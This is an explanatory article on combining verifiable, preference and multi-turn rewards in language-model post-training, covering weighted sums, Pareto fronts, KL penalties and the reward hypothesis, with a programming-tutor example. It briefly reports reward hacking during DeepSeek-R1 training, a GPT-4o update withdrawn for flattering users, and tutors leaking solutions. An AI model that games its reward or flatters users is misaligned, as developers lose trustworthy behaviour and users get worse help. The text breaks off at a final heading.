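# Why combining different alignment signals into one reward makes objectives trade off in language model training

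## Three kinds of feedback and how they become one number

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but does not make it a good assistant, so they then adjust it using feedback on its own answers, a phase called post-training. They want the answers to be correct and safe, people to find them helpful, and long conversations to make progress toward the user's goal. Each aim has its own measure, but the training algorithm usually works with one number per answer. Developers therefore combine the measures, and a gain on one aim often comes with a loss on another.

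### Policy, reward and update

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. An *objective* is one thing the developers want training to improve, and a *reward* is a number that scores a response on an objective. A training *update* slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training is a loop, repeated thousands of times, of sampling responses, scoring them and updating the parameters. Because the score doesn't show why a response did well, training also reinforces responses that scored well for bad reasons.

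Suppose a company trains a programming tutor for beginners. A student's loop skips the last item of a list, and she asks why. The tutor could paste a corrected loop, or it could suggest that she print the index on each pass and see where it stops. The company rewards three things:

- correctness: any code the tutor shows passes its tests;
- being liked: people would choose this reply over another;
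- later ability: the student can afterwards write a similar loop by herself.

Pasting the answer probably does well on the first two rewards and badly on the last. Being liked can be a misleading signal even on its own. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users. The tutor's rewards stand for three groups of signals. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these groups in presenting its training method, MAHALO. The signals differ in what produces them, what values they take, how noisy they are and when they arrive.

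### Verifiable rewards

An automatic check produces a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. For a maths problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule can compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the computer runs the code on test cases. The reward comes once, when the response is complete. It is normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a solution with one mistake in the last line scores the same as nonsense.

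These checks make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones on average. On general science questions, the share of right answers recognised falls to between 35% and 58%. A checker that compares strings, for example, may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

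Unit tests tend to fail the other way, by passing bad programs, and this is the error that matters for a programming tutor. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a test suite with a gap rewards the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would. The damage can be small, though. In that study's experiment, a model trained on stricter tests ended only 0.2 percentage points ahead of one trained on the leaky tests.

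### Preference rewards

No program can check whether an explanation is pleasant to read. Developers instead show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

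P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here P is the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, people choose each response 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

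The formula puts no bounds on r and uses only differences in r. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A preference score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a 1 from a unit test does, so adding the two together is awkward.

The judge can also be another model. For the helpfulness scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled. The developers averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs for which the averaged result was clear.

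The score arrives when the response is complete, as a verifiable reward does, but the judgements behind it are much less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 of their own comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response 68% of the time, with 74% agreement where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and the comparisons concerned an assistant's use of personal memories, where tastes may be unusually unsettled. Different people also disagree with each other. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, three annotators choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of comparisons. Random guessing would give 6%, so there is a real signal, but at least one annotator dissented on most comparisons. Some developers avoid the problem by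 using only verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way, without a reward model whose noise "could dominate the gradient signal".

### Multi-turn rewards

No single reply from a tutor shows what a student can do after a lesson. A multi-turn reward scores how the conversation develops, so it depends on what the user says back. Because training needs thousands of conversations, researchers usually have a second language model play the user.

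Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a maths tutor this way. The tutor talks with a simulated student for up to 16 turns, and the student then attempts the problem several times. The main reward is the share of correct attempts, a number between 0 and 1. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, allow 22 turns and give a harder exam, in which the student attempts a new variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden. The reward is based on how much the student's success rate has risen since before the lesson. Other designs need no exam, such as the one in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), where the reward is the simulated user's rating, averaged over all turns.

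The categories overlap, since a rule can mark the student's exam and make the result verifiable as well. The tutoring signal is distinct because it depends on how another party, the student, responds. In both tutoring studies it arrives only after the last turn, and because the student's replies vary at random, the same opening question can lead to a good lesson or a poor one. Repeating the lesson does not remove the error caused by differences between simulated and real students. Macina and colleagues treat success with human learners as a separate question from success with their simulated student.

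### From a score to an update

Whatever the source of the reward, maximising it without restraint is risky. A reward model gives sensible scores for text like the text it learned from, and a policy that moves far away from such text can collect high scores for bad answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly describes the core objective as a proxy reward for human preferences together with a penalty on distance. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

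E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy produces. The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the policy's responses and measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old. β controls how strongly this drift is penalized. Practice varies widely. DeepSeek-AI used a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, while *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using no KL penalty for its 688-billion-parameter model.

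To raise the average reward, the algorithm has to know which responses were better than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, finds out by sampling a group of G responses to the same prompt and comparing them. The *advantage* of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the tutor writes four replies and only one passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the (sample) standard deviation is 0.5. The good reply gets an advantage of +1.5 and each of the others −0.5. The update then raises the probability of every token in the good reply and lowers that of every token in the rest, in proportion to these numbers. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. With a multi-turn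 reward the same number goes to every token the model wrote in the whole conversation, so that, as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) observes, a useful question, an error and its later repair all get the same credit.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the sampling loop and without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-regularised objective above, whose best policy has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward:

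L = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ is the rejected one, and training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Each step makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and the pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly affect the update most. DPO can also use correctness if someone first turns it into pairs, for example by matching a program that passes its tests with one that fails.

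### Where the signals merge

The commonest place is the reward itself. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual method as adding up all the rewards and running GRPO on the total. With a weight for each objective, the total is

s = w₁·r₁ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Researchers call this step *scalarization*. In the tutor example, with invented numbers, the pasted loop scores 1 for correctness, 2.0 for being liked and 0.1 for later ability, while the hint scores 1, 0.8 and 0.6. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, the pasted loop wins by 2.1 to 2.0. If the weight on being liked is halved, the hint wins by 1.8 to 1.6. The company has to choose these weights in advance, even though the three scores have no common unit.

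*DeepSeek-R1* describes a large model whose reward in the final stage of training is the sum of rule checks, preference scores and the share of words in the intended language. The language term slightly lowered the model's performance, but the developers kept it because people find the result easier to read. They used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had seen that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better.

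Objectives can also be combined when no single response receives several scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that mixes prompts from maths, code, chat, safety, search and other areas. Each prompt has a reward suited to it, and all the rewards update the same parameters. The proportion of prompts from each area then affects how much each objective influences training, much as weights do in a combined reward.

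A developer using DPO can keep a separate set of preference pairs for each objective, ranked by that objective's standard, compute a loss L₁, …, Lₙ on each set, and minimise α₁·L₁ + … + αₙ·Lₙ, where the α are again weights. This merges the signals one step later than summing rewards does, but each training step still updates the parameters using only the weighted sum of the losses' gradients.

Pooling is a cruder method, in which the developer puts all the pairs into one dataset and drops the record of which question the judge was answering. If one annotator marked the pasted loop as clearer and another marked the hint as better teaching, the dataset ranks the same two replies in both orders, and DPO treats this as inconsistency about a single quality. The number of pairs collected for each criterion sets its weight, without anyone having chosen it.

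Combining signals can still be useful. The developers of A.X K2 trained several capabilities together because they found that reinforcement learning on one alone often taught the model to exploit that capability's reward while it got worse at things the training did not cover. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a reward combining a rubric, an overall score and code checks gave better results than the rubric or the overall score alone. The test measured how well the model followed explicit instructions, which the code checks also measure, so the gain from adding them is not surprising.

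### Pareto optimality

To judge a compromise between objectives, we need a standard that does not depend on the weights. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) says that one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto optimal*, and the set of such policies is the *Pareto front*.

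Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions of their maths tutor with different penalties for poor teaching, which includes giving the answer away. With no penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, and the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of 1.25, the figures were 29.1 points and 15.1%. Each tutor is better on one measure, so choosing between them means deciding how much leaking to accept for a given gain. With a penalty of 1.0, the student gained 24.7 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 18.4% of conversations. The 1.25 version is better on both measures, so these two objectives give no reason to choose the 1.0 version. A smaller penalty should have left the student's gain higher, so the poor result probably comes from chance variation in training rather than a limit on what tutors can do.

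A Pareto front depends on which policies are compared. The same study tested DeepSeek V3, a far larger general model with no tutor training. It achieved a gain of 39.3 points with 46.6% leaked, which dominates the tutor trained without a penalty. A trade-off between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that the task itself makes the trade-off unavoidable.

### Two complaints

Shen and colleagues argue that when objectives conflict, the usual methods train inefficiently and leave the user little control. Generating responses is the slow part of reinforcement learning on a large model, and it took up most of A.X K2's running time. If two rewards push the parameters in opposite directions, or if different mixtures of rewards add up to the same total, some of that work produces no improvement. A fair test would give the usual methods and one that keeps the objectives separate the same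 amount of computing, then check whether the latter improves more on all of them.

The complaint about control is that users can't change the reward weights after training. The company chose those weights, and training built them into the tutor's parameters, so a beginner who needs hints and a professional who wants the corrected loop before a deadline get the same balance. Either can ask for something different in the prompt, but only within the range of behaviour that training has left the model, and the company has to train again to change the weights. The complaint is a strong one if other methods let a user shift the balance after training without making the tutor worse at everything else.

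## Trade-offs set by the task and trade-offs added by the weighted sum

Penalising the maths tutor for giving away solutions made it leak fewer of them, but its students improved less. The task itself may explain part of that loss, since a student who has seen the solution will usually find the problem easier. Training on a weighted sum may also contribute. It can miss a better policy because no choice of weights gives that policy the highest score, or because training fails to find the policy even with the right weights. Whether such weights exist is a geometric question with a fairly clear answer. Whether training will find the policy is harder to settle, and some of the disagreement among researchers comes from treating the two as one question.

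### Three replies and a coin flip

Suppose the programming tutor has only three possible replies to the student with the faulty loop. The company scores each on two objectives, with invented numbers:

| Reply | Fixes the program now | Leaves the student something to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loop | 1 | 0 |
| Bare question | 0 | 1 |
| Partial hint | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the hint never has the highest total. Neither of the other replies dominates it, though, so if the tutor had to give the same reply every time, the hint would be Pareto optimal but no value of w would select it.

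But a language model samples its replies, so a tutor can give the loop half the time and the question the other half. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats the hint on both objectives. Always giving the hint is therefore a poor policy on average, and optimizing the weighted sum correctly rules it out. The conflict comes from the scores themselves. Because no reply's two scores add up to more than 1, no policy's averages can either, and the Pareto front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

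The student reads a single reply, though, not the average. She gets either a loop with nothing left to learn or a question with no help. Suppose a reply is only as useful to her as the worse of its two scores. The hint is then worth 0.4, while the loop and the question are each worth 0, so the coin-flipping tutor always gives her a reply worth 0. The worse of that tutor's two average scores is 0.5, but the average of its replies' worse scores is 0. The second figure can never exceed the first, so a policy can look balanced on average when none of its replies is balanced. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of returns for this kind of reason, and gives autonomous driving as a case where the distribution matters.

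A company that cares about each individual reply can still train on one number by setting each reply's reward to the smaller of its two scores. The hint then gets the highest reward. The problem in this example comes from adding the scores, not from using a single number.

### Why weighted sums can reach every good average

For single replies, the general result follows from convexity. A policy's average reward on each objective is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all replies y, so mixing two policies mixes their averages in the same proportion. The achievable averages therefore form a *convex* set, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points is also achievable. Every Pareto optimal point lies on the edge of this set, where a flat surface can touch it without cutting into it. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the weights for which no policy has a higher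 weighted sum.

For longer interactions, the convexity of the set of achievable averages needs a proof, because a policy that randomises at each step does not simply mix whole interactions. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved it in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for finitely many states and actions, with policies whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was not convex, and that this was the main reason for thinking weighted sums too weak. They add that convexity follows from older results on decision problems with constraints.

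*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for interactions of fixed length, the set of achievable scores is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. If all weights are positive, the policies that maximise some weighted sum are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. If a weight may be zero, the maximisers also include *weakly* Pareto optimal policies, for which no alternative is strictly better on every objective. For example, a policy scoring (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto optimal if the alternative scores (0.8, 0.7), and a sum with no weight on the second objective is the same for both.

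So a weighted sum adds no trade-off between averages if training maximises it exactly over all stochastic policies. This guarantee fails for deterministic policies, as Qiu and colleagues also show and the hint example illustrates. The failure can matter in practice because many developers run a model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. The coin-flipping tutor then gives everyone the same reply.

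### What happens when the weight crosses one half

The theorem guarantees that some weights make a good policy one of those that maximize the weighted sum, but not that training will return that policy. In the example, the tutor always pastes the loop if w is above 0.5 and always asks the question if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two gets the same score. Lu, Herman and Yu describe this as the general case, in which almost all weights lead to a corner of the set, whereas almost all Pareto optimal averages lie between corners and need a stochastic policy. Even with the right weights, an algorithm may return any of the tied policies.

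The same tie arises when the goal is fairness between the objectives. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the highest achievable worst average equals the optimal value of a suitably weighted sum. Here the optimal weighted total is the larger of w and 1 − w. Its minimum is 0.5, at w = 0.5, which matches the worst average of the coin-flipping tutor. But a tutor that always pastes the loop also has a weighted total of 0.5 at those weights, even though its worst average is 0.

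The KL penalty softens the jump. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β), with the weighted total s as the reward. If the reference policy π₀ gives each of the three replies a probability of one third, the share of conversations in which the tutor pastes the loop is:

| Weight w | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
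|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | under 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.50 | undetermined | 50% | 42% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| 0.55 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |

With β = 0.1, the share changes gradually as the weight changes, but with β = 0.01 most of the change happens within a narrow range of weights. At 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, the share would go from 12% to 88% between w = 0.499 and w = 0.501. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but it suggests that a light KL penalty gives a developer little fine control over the trade-off.

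Lu, Herman and Yu prove a result of this kind for a bonus on randomness, such as the entropy of the policy's choices. With the bonus, each set of weights has a single best set of averages, and these averages move continuously as the weights change. The KL penalty has the same curvature, so it has the same effect on single replies. On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm learned faster and achieved higher returns than earlier weighted-sum methods. On the hopping robot, however, the strongest of four bonus settings lowered final performance. The KL penalty has a similar drawback for the tutor. At β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the tutor still gives the hint 16% of the time because the reference policy does, and its averages are about 0.48 instead of 0.5.

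### The optimum as a product of specialists

The same formula shows what an ideal training run on a weighted sum would produce. Train one specialist policy πᵢ for each objective, all with the same reference policy and the same β. Each specialist's optimum is

πᵢ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x)

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives exp(rᵢ/β) = Zᵢ · πᵢ/π₀. The optimum for the weighted sum is proportional to π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β), and the exponential splits into a product of the terms exp(rᵢ/β), each raised to the power wᵢ. Substituting for each term, and dropping the Zᵢ because they don't depend on y, leaves

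π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 − w₁ − … − wₙ) · π₁(y | x)^(w₁) · … · πₙ(y | x)^(wₙ)

If the weights add up to 1, the reference policy cancels out. The best policy for the weighted sum is then the product of the specialist policies, each raised to the power of its weight, with the result rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A product of the specialists' distributions behaves differently from a mixture of them. At β = 0.1, the specialist in fixing programs gives the loop 99.7% of the time, the hint 0.25% and the question 0.005%. For the other specialist, the figures for the loop and the question are swapped. Handing each conversation to one of them at random would produce the hint in 0.25% of conversations. The product with equal weights produces it in 16%, as before, because each specialist gives the other's most likely reply a much lower probability than it gives the hint. A weighted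 sum with a KL penalty can therefore produce compromise replies, provided the reference policy already gives them some probability.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, the specialists already contain all the information needed for any balance of the objectives. Logit mixing, in which developers combine several models' next-token scores during generation, is based on this idea. If training on the weighted sum ends with a much lower total reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, than the product of specialists would have, the weights did not cause the shortfall.

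### Minimising the largest shortfall

*Tchebycheff scalarization* replaces the sum with a maximum. For each objective, take the best average V*ᵢ that any policy can achieve, subtract the average Vᵢ of the policy in question, and multiply this shortfall by a weight λᵢ. Training then minimises the largest result:

maxᵢ λᵢ · (V*ᵢ + ι − Vᵢ)

where ι is a very small positive constant. In the tutor example both best averages are 1. If the tutor must always give the same reply and both weights are 0.5, the loop and the question have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 and the hint has one of 0.3 (ignoring ι), so the hint wins. If the tutor may mix, giving the loop a share p and the question the rest, the weighted shortfalls are λ₁(1 − p) and λ₂p. With weights that add up to 1, the larger of the two is smallest at p = λ₁. A weight of 0.7 on fixing the program then means pasting the loop 70% of the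 time, where a weighted sum would paste it every time.

Qiu and colleagues recommend the method because it covers every Pareto optimal policy, including deterministic ones, and because different weights can pick out different points on a flat part of the front. However, the developer needs to know the best achievable value of each objective, which may mean training a specialist for each. The maximum also has kinks where a different objective becomes the worst, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by reformulating the objective so that an algorithm can alternate between updating the policy, the specialists and a set of inner weights. Their algorithm applies only to stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient method for deterministic ones as an open question.

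Used this way, the method also does not help the student who reads one reply. It compares averages, so with equal weights it ranks the coin-flipping tutor above the hint. A company that wants the hint has to apply the formula to each reply separately.

### The case that fixed weights fall short

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a weighted sum with fixed weights provably misses the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. They add that non-convex fronts arise in language model training because sampling responses makes the objectives highly non-linear in the model's parameters.

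The non-linearity alone is not enough for the argument to work. A tutor that pastes the loop with probability σ(θ) and asks the question otherwise depends non-linearly on its parameter θ, but its averages still fill the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Sampling also makes the set of averages convex. The argument works only if the model cannot represent some policies or training gets stuck in a local optimum.

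A model's limits and the weighted sum can both add trade-offs, as in a two-turn tutoring lesson. On each turn the tutor either tells or asks. One objective scores 1 if it tells on both turns, the other scores 1 if it asks on both, and any other lesson scores 0 on both objectives. Suppose the model can't take its first move into account, so it asks with the same probability p on each turn. Its average scores are (1 − p)² and p². At p = 0.5 they are 0.25 each, and no other p improves both. A tutor that remembered its first move and repeated it could average 0.5 on both, so the model's limits have added a trade-off. The weighted sum then leaves only the extremes, because w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 whatever the weights.

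Local optimisation makes this worse. The slope of the total with respect to p is 2(p − w), so small upward steps lead to p = 1 from any starting point above w. With w = 0.6, which gives telling the larger weight, and a start at p = 0.7, the total rises from 0.25 to 0.4 while the average for telling falls from 0.09 to 0 (an instance of cross-objective interference). Starting at p = 0.5 would have led to p = 0, where the total is 0.6. Theoretical guarantees are therefore weaker in such settings. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines a Tchebycheff-style objective with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the objectives are non-convex, it guarantees only a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once.

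Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two ways of changing rewards during training. The simpler one keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the front found so far, as measured by *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of scores that at least one saved version matches or beats. Since the factor is the same for every response in a step, it can't change the balance between objectives. It should have no effect under GRPO as defined in the previous section, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The GRPO results fit this, as response length didn't change in a consistent direction. With the method, responses went from 701 to 619 tokens under the weights that favour accuracy, but from 650 to 731 under those that favour brevity and clarity. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm,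 the method improved all three objectives for two of the three weight settings, though the reported results are from the fastest-converging of three runs.

The more ambitious method changes the weights themselves. At each step it computes the gradient gᵢ of each objective, the direction in parameter space that raises that objective fastest. It then multiplies each weight by exp(c · Iᵢ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here c is a step size and Iᵢ is the inner product of gᵢ with the sum of all the gradients. An objective gains weight if it still has a steep gradient or if improving it helps the others.

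The main test trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three pass-or-fail rewards: one for a correct answer, one for a response shorter than the recent average, and one for visible steps, which a rule detected from words such as "first" and "second". The GRPO results below are averages over the versions on each run's Pareto front. The last row comes from the experiment on the simpler method, which used a constant learning rate.

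| Weights (accuracy, brevity, clarity) | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed: equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing with the gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, constant learning rate | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

In the same experiment, the gradient method matched the accuracy of the accuracy-focused fixed-weight run with 22% fewer tokens. Fixed weights did practically as well once the learning rate was held constant, so this result gives no sign of a region that fixed weights cannot reach. The gradient method may still save training steps. Under GRPO, it took 62.6 steps on average to reach its front, against 71.5 for fixed weights. The model learned brevity quickly, brevity's weight fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy,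 which was still improving. This shift is better evidence for the researchers' argument that some objectives take longer to learn than others than it is for their geometric argument. Rerunning training with the final weights fixed from the start would test the geometric argument directly.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also report that changing the weights helped little for Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy. They suspect that these models lack the capacity to improve both accuracy and brevity, or that earlier training has already exhausted the possible gains.

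Results on simulated control tasks also suggest that optimisation is a bottleneck. The method in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) keeps linear weights but processes each objective separately first and applies the weights late in each update. It finds broader fronts than earlier methods. However, it also rewards diverse behaviour and limits each objective's update non-linearly, so the late weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

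### Can one number express any goal?

A more basic dispute is whether a single reward can express what people want at all. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They treated multiple objectives as a special case, because a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry.

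The best-known objection to the weighted sum is that no choice of weights makes solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front optimal. The convexity theorem removes this problem for averages over stochastic policies, but not for deterministic policies or for a user who judges single replies. Critics also object that a weighted sum cannot express strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using helpfulness only to break ties. With any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain in helpfulness will outweigh a small enough risk of harm.

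Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a single reward can express. Their question is narrower than Silver's, since it concerns goals and makes no claim about intelligence. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, meaning probability distributions over histories of what happens. A reward that depends only on the latest step, added up over time with a suitable discount, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

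- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of a third prospect C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
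- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The strict safety rule breaks continuity, because it ranks any gamble that includes a chance of harm below a safe but unhelpful reply. A limit on an average breaks independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example that also applies to the maths tutors. Suppose a company wants the largest student gain but allows at most 50% of conversations to leak the solution. It must choose the tutor with a penalty of 1.25, which leaked in 15.1% of conversations, over the tutor with no penalty, which had the larger gain but leaked in 89.5%. Now suppose a third tutor that never leaks handles half the conversations, and one of these two handles the rest. The leak rates fall to about 8% and 45%, both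 within the limit, so the company now prefers the tutor with no penalty.

By contrast, the student who values a reply by the worse of its two scores breaks none of the first four conditions, since she aims to maximise the average of one number. Bowling and colleagues note that these four are enough when the reward may depend on the whole history. Language model developers often score a complete response or conversation, so the fifth condition matters less to them than in settings where the reward depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no adequate reward of that kind.

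Completeness is the most debatable of the four in practice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that it rules out values people can't compare, and mention happiness and justice as possible examples. Someone may have no view on how much happiness a given amount of justice is worth, which is different from being indifferent between the two, but a reward function has to set some exchange rate. A company that releases a single tutor also settles on some balance between being liked and teaching well, whether or not it had a view on what that balance should be.

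Meeting the five conditions guarantees only that a suitable number exists. That number may not be a weighted sum of the scores the company already collects, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. Vamplew and colleagues think designers are unlikely to specify the right trade-off at the first attempt, and that priorities will change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, but one trained only on the total has no record of how its behaviour scored on each objective. This argument applies even to a goal that meets all five conditions.

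## Why the weights do not set the priorities

Two rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence on training. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward affects the update only through the differences it makes among those responses. The size of those differences depends on the reward's unit as well as its weight. Suppose a company cares equally about correctness and being liked, and gives the two rewards equal weights. If preference scores vary by several points and a unit test gives only 0 or 1, the preference scores will determine most comparisons.

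### Scores without a common unit

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves each prompt's preference scores with an arbitrary offset, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. The offset causes problems when a developer compares scores across prompts or sets one threshold for all prompts. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also causes problems when a developer puts the scores through a non-linear formula.

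A weight multiplies differences between scores, and these differences measure how consistently raters choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the first. Suppose 99% of raters choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one. The difference is 4.6. Now suppose a reply explains loops wrongly, but so subtly that only 60% of raters choose the correct version over it. That difference is 0.4, so the trivial spelling mistake counts about eleven times as much as the wrong explanation, because raters agree about it more.

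Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the raters' choices as

log(p/(1 − p)) = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value a rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention the comparison gets (not the KL coefficient), and η is a default leaning, such as a taste for confident answers. An even vote can mean that two responses are equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Xing proves that the choices alone, however many a developer collects, aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

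Uneven attention across comparisons can put the scores in the wrong order, whereas equal attention would only stretch or shrink them. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A because B's 88% win rate over C raises its score so much.

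One way to address this problem is to ignore the size of the gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which uses only the rank of each response within its group. This avoids overinterpreting the scores, but it treats a trivial gap between neighbouring responses like a large one.

The spread of a pass-or-fail check depends instead on the share of responses that pass. If that share is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half pass, 0.22 when 5% or 95% pass, and zero when all or none do. The check's spread therefore changes as the model learns, even though what counts as a pass stays the same.

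### How much influence each reward gets

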